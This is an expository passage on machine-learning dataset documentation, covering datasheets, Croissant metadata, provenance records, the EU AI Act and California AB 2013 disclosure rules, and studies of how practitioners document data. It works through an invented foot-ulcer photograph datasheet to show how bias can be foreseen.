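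These formats largely leave out the risk of attack. Appel (2025) reviews the literature in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and proposes adding a security section to datasheets. A small number of malicious documents can affect even a large language model, so it would help to know who could alter the data before training.

### Records that software can read

Software cannot easily search or compare documents written in prose. *Croissant* (2024) introduced a machine-readable format, which is published by MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. A Croissant file describes a dataset's files and their structure so that a program can find the dataset and load it for training. Creators must also give the dataset's name, description, web address, licence, creator and publication date, but these details are little help in foreseeing bias.

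*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension that adds more useful entries on how people collected the data, the annotators' instructions and backgrounds, the number of labels per item, known limitations and sensitive personal information. According to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), the extended format has 30 main fields, 10 basic and 20 about responsible AI. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made the extension compulsory for datasets submitted in 2026.

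Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want creators to reflect on their choices while filling in each datasheet. Arda and colleagues tested whether language models could fill in the 30 Croissant fields by reading the paper that introduced each dataset. Human reviewers judged the values supplied by Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully correct in 83.4% of their ratings. All the systems tested were far from reliable on long answers about responsible AI, which are the most likely to reveal a bias.

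The reviewers also disagreed with one another about some fields. For "publisher", some accepted the website hosting the data, while others expected the conference or the authors' institution. A program can check that a field is filled in, but not that everyone understood it the same way.

### A worked datasheet

Suppose a company wants to help nurses decide which diabetic patients with foot ulcers need to see a specialist. It collects 12,000 photographs, labels each "infected" or "not infected", and writes a datasheet. The table shows a shortened version of this invented datasheet and, for each answer, the problem a careful reader could foresee.

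| Question | The company's answer | Foreseeable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the photographs from? | 6,000 from a specialist hospital, 3,000 of them infected, and 6,000 from local clinics, 600 of them infected. The hospital uses a different camera. | Shortcut: the model may recognise the camera |
| How did you select patients? | We included those with at least two appointments. | Representation bias: too few patients who find it hard to travel |
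| Which groups do they show? | 500 photographs show dark skin, 50 of them infected. | Representation bias: too few examples of dark skin |
| What does the label record? | Whether a doctor prescribed antibiotics within a week. | Measurement bias: a prescription is a proxy for infection |
| Who else assigned labels? | Two nurses from one clinic judged 2,000 photographs that had no prescription record. | Labelling bias: the labels repeat these nurses' habits |
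| What did you remove? | Blurred photographs, most of them from home visits. | Representation bias: too few housebound patients |
| What is missing? | We did not record patients' circulation. | Aggregation bias: poor circulation can hide the redness of an infection |
| What are the terms of use? | Patients agreed to the development of medical software only. | No bias, but an insurer could not use the data to set prices |

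Infection is present in 50% of the hospital's photographs and 10% of the clinics'. The camera is therefore strong evidence about the label, although it has nothing to do with the patient's foot. A developer who notices this could photograph some patients with both cameras and check whether the model's answer changes.

The entry on skin colour also shows that an ordinary test would be too small. If the company sets aside a random fifth of the photographs for testing, only about ten will show infected ulcers on dark skin. Each one the model misses will lower its measured detection rate for that group by about 10 percentage points, so the result will depend heavily on chance.

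A vaguer datasheet would conceal these problems. "Labels come from clinical records" is true of most of the photographs, but it does not disclose that prescriptions were used as a proxy. A real datasheet also lacks the last column, so a developer who did not know that poor circulation can hide an infection would see no problem in the missing measurements.

### Tracing where data came from

A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, while data provenance records the steps that produced it. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (Vonderhaar, Procko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes provenance from metadata in general. Metadata can be any description of a file, such as its size, whereas provenance covers who made or changed the file, how and when. Provenance does not show whether an example affected a model, which influence scores try to estimate.

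A web standard called PROV-O describes provenance in terms of entities, such as files, activities, such as cleaning, and agents, meaning the people or programs responsible. Part of the record for the foot-ulcer photographs might look like this:

1. On 3 March, the hospital's data team exported 6,500 photographs from patient records into file A.
2. On 10 March, version 1.2 of a cleaning program deleted 500 blurred photographs from file A and saved the rest as file B.
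3. In April, two nurses labelled the photographs in file B that had no prescription record, and the company saved the result as file C.

Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets dataset creators record the provenance of a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single label. They can also record the age and gender of the person who assigned each label. A developer could then check whether men and women label the same kind of picture differently, although such details might make annotators easier to identify.

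Creators can show which file a record describes by including a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. Suppose a patient withdraws consent and the creators release a new version without that patient's photographs. A developer who kept the hash of the training file can tell whether the model learned from the old version or the new one. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since its creators calculated the code, but not that its contents were correct.

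For datasets that change all the time, MLCommons recommends hashes only for finished files. A collection of share prices with one file per year, for example, would have a hash for every year except the current one.

According to MLCommons (2026), Croissant 1.1 can also express terms of use as standard codes, so that software can check whether a proposed use is allowed. But a valid code can still be the wrong one. The specification describes one example as a policy that allows general research use, but the code in that example permits health, medical or biomedical use.

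Records in a separate file can get lost when people copy a dataset. Vonderhaar and colleagues therefore store provenance inside each image file. Their example is a picture of two dogs made with Flux, an image generator. The file contains the generator's version, the prompt, the number of steps and the random seed.

This keeps the record attached to the picture when someone moves the picture to another collection, but the record can still be wrong. In the example, the picture of two dogs is named "image_of_person". Programs that resize or convert images can also discard the record, and developers routinely resize images before training. Vonderhaar and colleagues entered the details by hand, and expect that even an automated version would be hard to use for hundreds of thousands of images.

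### What breaks the chain

When developers scrape data from the web, the record of its origin often starts only with the crawl. A crawler can record a page's address and the date, but usually not who wrote the text, whether that person would object to its use, or where the page's owner copied it from. With collections of image links, such as LAION, pages also change and disappear, so two developers who download from the same list in different years may get different images.

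Merging datasets can leave gaps in a record of sources that was complete. Bender and Friedman ask anyone who builds a dataset from older ones to attach the data statements for all of them, but this becomes difficult when a corpus has thousands of sources. Deduplication can cause less obvious gaps. If a newspaper posts a notice forbidding copying and another website reprints an article without the notice, deduplication may keep only the reprint. Someone reading the record would then see no objection to the use of the text.

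For synthetic data, creators can record which model produced each example and with what prompt. Tracing the data further back requires the provenance of that model's own training data, which its developer may not have disclosed. The model's identity matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from examples written by the same kind of model, even though nobody could detect those traits by reading the examples. A developer who knows which model wrote the examples can foresee this risk.

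### EU rules for high-risk systems

Laws can require developers to keep some of these records. The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and the AI in many medical devices.

Article 10 of the Act covers data used for training, validation and testing. Providers must have suitable procedures for design choices, the origin and collection of the data, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. They must check the data for gaps and for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and act to prevent or reduce such biases. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct these biases.

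Two of the requirements match problems found in real systems. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A similar rule would have required the company behind the American health-care algorithm to state that it used spending to measure need. Providers must also look particularly closely for bias where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in predictive policing.

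Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It sets no numerical thresholds, so the company with the foot-ulcer photographs would have to decide whether 500 pictures of dark skin are enough and justify that decision.

Providers put this information in technical documentation, which they must keep available to regulators for ten years but do not have to publish. Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation must contain and mentions datasheets by name. It requires the provider to describe the training data in general terms, state their provenance, and explain how it obtained and selected them and how people labelled and cleaned them. Customers receive information about the datasets only where appropriate.

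The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and those built only for scientific research. A system used in a high-risk field may also fall outside the rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

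### Public summaries for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used to train each model. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

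The Commission published a compulsory template for the summary in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and state whether they licensed data, collected them from users or generated them with other models. For scraped data, they must describe their crawlers and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, and no provider has to list individual works.

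The template leaves out much of what a reader would need to foresee a bias. Providers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They must describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content, but not their quality filters or how often they repeated each source. A summary could therefore show that a model's training text came from Common Crawl without showing that a filter had removed many of the pages in African American English.

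Providers must give the Commission's AI Office more detail on request, including how they filtered the data and what methods they used to detect bias. Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from giving this extra detail unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The rules do not cover models used only for research before release.

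### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) to post a "high-level summary" of the training data on their websites. It applies to systems released to the public in California since the start of 2022. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system, for example by fine-tuning it, must also post a summary.

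The law lists 12 items for the summary. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number and types of data points, and the dates of collection and first use. They must state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and whether they used synthetic data. They must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data and why, but they don't have to say which groups' text this removed. None of the 12 items concerns who labelled the data or which people are missing from the data.

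The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or operating aircraft. It also exempts systems made for national security, military or defence purposes if only federal bodies can use them.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, challenged the law in federal court in December 2025. It argued that the disclosures would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case was pending.

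The two public-disclosure laws, Article 53 and AB 2013, leave out many of the systems in which researchers have documented bias, including risk scores and hiring models that only classify people. From August 2028, the company with the foot-ulcer photographs would have to document the cameras and the prescriptions for regulators if it sold its model in Europe as part of a medical device. Neither law would require it to give the public this information, because the model is neither general-purpose nor generative.

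## How data work is done and recorded in practice

The company with the foot-ulcer photographs could answer most of the datasheet's questions because it had collected the data itself. Many developers know much less about their data. Interviews with these developers show how faults enter a dataset, and studies of published records show how much a later user could find out about the data.

### Faults that surface late

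Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for tasks such as diagnosing cancer, assessing loans and detecting landslides. Of the interviewees, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda or Ghana. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a chain of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

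In one case, developers in India trained a model to predict where poachers would strike. They knew too little about poaching to see what their records left out. Patrollers told them that the predictions were wrong only after the model was in use. When the developers looked into this with the patrollers, they learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Any records held back for testing would have had the same gaps. Following the predictions could have concentrated the patrols, which were already short of resources, in a few areas and left others open to poachers.

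The table shows the four causes that Sambasivan and colleagues identified. Some interviewees described more than one.

| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions differ from the training data | 54.7% | Specks of dust on images made a model miss eye disease |
| Developers lack knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | The missing poaching attacks |
| Data collectors have other priorities | 32.1% | A GPS app recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes because nobody reset it |
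| Organisations document data poorly | 20.8% | A medical robotics project lost four months of data after collaborators changed its format |

Poor incentives contributed to many of these faults. Developers said that new models brought them publications and jobs, and that nobody noticed improvements to data. A community health worker in India had stopped collecting data carefully because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month either way, and some field workers made data up.

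Good notes can limit the damage. One team collecting data in a Nordic ocean recorded even the time of a lunch break, and that note later helped the team diagnose a fault and save much of the dataset.

The 92% figure comes from interviews and does not measure how often AI projects fail. The researchers found interviewees partly through their own contacts and relied on their accounts without inspecting the datasets. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, which would raise the figure, but interviewees could not report faults they had not noticed, which would lower it. The regional comparisons rest on very few people. Poor documentation affected five people in the African group (35.7%) and two in the American group (12.5%).

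*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes another interview study, of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient" for teams to understand the data.

### Labels that depend on who assigns them

One interviewee in Sambasivan and colleagues' study used insurers' past decisions as labels. This person estimated that 10% to 15% of them were wrong, and pointed out that two assessors could see the same claim differently.

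Some disagreements between annotators are related to their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people about their beliefs and had them rate how toxic 15 posts were. Conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic. Instructions also affect how annotators label data. In an earlier experiment, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect.

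Developers often collect several labels for each item and keep only the majority's answer. Suppose a phrase insults a group that makes up 20% of the annotators, and only members of that group recognise the insult. If five randomly chosen annotators label each post containing the phrase, those who recognise it will be the majority on only about 6% of the posts. With 15 annotators per post, the figure falls to 0.4%. Using more annotators per post therefore makes the labels more consistent but less likely to reflect the minority's view.

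An average keeps more information than a majority vote, but it can still be ambiguous. An average of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 could mean that most people found a post slightly offensive, or that a fifth of them found it extremely offensive and the rest saw nothing wrong.

Developers can preserve disagreement among annotators by keeping every annotator's label. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a model to predict each annotator's answer separately. It performed as well as or better than a model trained only on the majority's answers.

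Someone still has to decide whose answers the finished product should follow. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Lam and colleagues, describes a system that lets developers choose the mix of annotators whose verdict the model predicts. The mixes practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications. Nobody can make this choice later if the dataset's creators published only the majority's answer, even if they described the annotators well.

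### What published records contain

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, provides a template for a "dataset card", which resembles a short datasheet. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with anything written on it, but these datasets received 95.0% of all downloads.

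Popular datasets also had more complete cards. All five sections of the template were filled in for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or creators may write more once people start using their data.

Even in the popular cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. Yang and colleagues counted a section as complete if a program found its heading with some text below it, so a section that said only "no known biases" would count as much as a careful analysis.

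By 2026 Hugging Face had more than 500,000 public datasets, according to Arda and colleagues. They examined the papers that introduced 602 datasets, most of them popular, and found that the papers documented an average of 19.2 of the 30 fields in the extended Croissant format. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than 25% reported when the data were collected, and fewer than 25% reported what was missing from the data. Without the collection dates, a reader can't tell whether the data are too old to use.

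These counts are approximate. A language model extracted the information from 500 of the papers, and nobody checked the results. Some fields do not apply to every dataset, and creators may have put the information on a dataset card instead of in the paper.

Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, found larger gaps in four widely used collections of medical images. They scored each collection on 22 criteria, and the totals ranged from 20% to 39%. Five of the criteria concerned provenance: who labelled each image, their qualifications, the tool they used, the date, and whether anyone reviewed the label. The average score on these five was 8%.

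The criteria come from a standard that Muthu and Shalen themselves propose. One criterion is a marker file that a dataset would have no reason to include unless it followed such a standard. Information in an accompanying paper could earn at most half a point. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, scored zero on provenance. Yet in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) included its datasheet among 20 datasheets and model cards (similar documents for models) chosen for their quality. They found much in these documents that would help an engineer, but also repetition and uneven detail.

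A high score can be misleading too. Muthu and Shalen converted scans of 100 patients from one of the four collections to their standard, and the result passed all 21 automatic checks. But the radiologists in the original collection were anonymous, so the new records list only a "radiologist panel" as the annotator. A user still can't find out whether one radiologist labelled scans differently from the others.

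An entry can also be wrong, and counting filled-in fields would not reveal the error. Lawyers and machine-learning researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources. *A Large-Scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. The listed licence was often more permissive than the one the creator had chosen, so a developer who relied on it could break the terms without knowing.

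### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large models on what they disclose about their models and business. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models.

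The average fell partly because the index had new indicators and covered several companies for the first time. But Wan and colleagues also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect the effort put into reporting. The scores also depend only on what a company discloses, so it could earn full marks for describing a badly skewed dataset.

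Few companies quickly published the summaries of training content that the EU's AI Act requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five by January 12, 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of them had released updated models since the Commission published its template. The search covers only the period before enforcement began, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone and providers of older models had more time to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues also developed 242 measures for assessing the summaries, because official guidance does not explain how to judge whether one is good enough.

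Some large companies responded faster in California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published their summaries by January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, although the state's law sets no specific penalty. Another firm, Crowell, noted in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the law also doesn't define "high-level". OpenAI's summary briefly addresses each of the 12 required items, while Anthropic's is more structured.

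PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both companies describe their data in general terms and omit details of individual datasets that they consider commercially sensitive. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their summaries on these two, so general descriptions may become the norm.

### Whether a datasheet helps engineers notice problems

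Documentation can reduce bias only if people read it and act on it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice a problem. Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers, some still students, to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. All 23 received the same 171 photographs, of which 89% showed people who appeared to be white and 71% showed men. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 engineers, chosen at random, and asked everyone to think aloud for about 25 minutes.

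Seven of the 11 engineers with the datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without it. The result is encouraging but weak, because if the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The gap was also smaller for unrepresentative training data, which five engineers with the datasheet and four without it mentioned while they worked. Two others with the datasheet first raised privacy, after reading that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to the use of their images.

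Engineers did not always spot bias by looking at the data. One engineer, who had no datasheet, already knew about racial bias in face recognition but opened the photographs and thought they were "almost uniformly distributed".

Boyd wrote the datasheet for the experiment and stated in it that most users of the website that supplied the photographs were white and male. A real dataset's creators might not know this or might leave it out. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, which may have made both groups more alert to racial bias. Nobody built the system, so the experiment does not show whether a datasheet leads to a fairer model, although all four engineers who considered replacing the photographs had a datasheet.

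After the task, Boyd asked the engineers whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end of the interviews, all but one had named a problem, and that engineer had received the datasheet but never opened it. A team could therefore get some of a datasheet's benefit by asking the same question at a project meeting, which takes far less work than writing one. But an engineer can't answer the question well without knowing how someone else collected the data.

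### Why teams do not write datasheets

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger et al., 2022) reports interviews with 14 people on four teams at a large technology company. The interviewers asked each participant to answer 51 datasheet questions about a dataset the participant had recently used. The most obvious obstacle to documentation was a lack of reward. "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant said.

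Many participants thought the code that creates a dataset was the best documentation, partly because a separate document can become outdated. Code records some things precisely but leaves out others. In the foot-ulcer example, it would show that a program had deleted blurred photographs, but not that most of those photographs came from home visits.

Participants also tended to write for themselves and leave out what a stranger would need to know. They rarely connected the questions to fairness until the researchers prompted them. When asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use their data, five answered with some version of "no".

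The format did not suit their work well either. Datasheets describe fixed datasets, but 10 of the 14 participants chose data that arrive continuously. They also wanted software to fill in as much of the form as possible, the kind of automation that Gebru and colleagues oppose.

Most participants nevertheless found the exercise useful. One team had already started recording its sources after someone built a model on data of unknown origin. Heger and colleagues also describe a survey in which about 60% of data scientists expected someone to reuse their data, but a quarter to a third did not do even basic documentation, such as labelling the columns.

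The study covers only one company, but its findings suggest that teams will document their data when they benefit from it or can't proceed without it. Scientific conferences can require documentation before they accept a dataset paper. According to Arda and colleagues, 16% of surveyed authors with dataset papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting the data and producing Croissant files. The requirements therefore seem manageable for most authors, although the surveys left out anyone who gave up or whose paper was rejected.

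### How much to disclose

Companies have stronger reasons to withhold details about their data than the time it takes to document them. Experiments on selecting text show that a good filter or mixture of sources can greatly improve a model, so publishing the details could help competitors. xAI made this argument when it challenged California's law. Naming sources can also invite lawsuits. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

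The risk of lawsuits is a poor argument against a legal duty to disclose, because one purpose of the EU's summaries is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Trade secrecy is a better argument, but it applies to some parts of a datasheet more than others. A company could report what share of pages in African American English its filter removed without revealing how the filter works. Disclosing that a label measures medical spending, or that only two nurses assigned a set of labels, would also give competitors little they could use.

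Some developers, such as the Allen Institute with Olmo 3, disclose far more than others. IBM's score shows that a large company can be open about most of what the index measures. But the Allen Institute is a non-profit, and IBM mainly sells to other businesses, which may demand this information. Companies that compete for consumers might lose more by being equally open.

Documenting a dataset can conflict with privacy, because the details that help reveal a bias can also identify people. If a clinic's datasheet gives each annotator's age, gender and native language, colleagues may be able to work out who assigned which labels. Removing these details protects the annotators but makes it impossible to check whether their backgrounds affected the labels. The people in the data face a similar problem, since measuring how well a dataset covers a minority usually requires recording who belongs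 to that minority.

A partial solution is to publish totals for each group, give each annotator a random code, and let only approved auditors see personal details. Users could then check whether one annotator's labels differed from the rest, though a code attached to enough labels might still reveal who the annotator is. The EU's rules similarly give regulators more information about training data than they give the public. But academics and journalists, not regulators, uncovered the biases in facial analysis, the health-care algorithm and COMPAS, so restricted access would need to include them.
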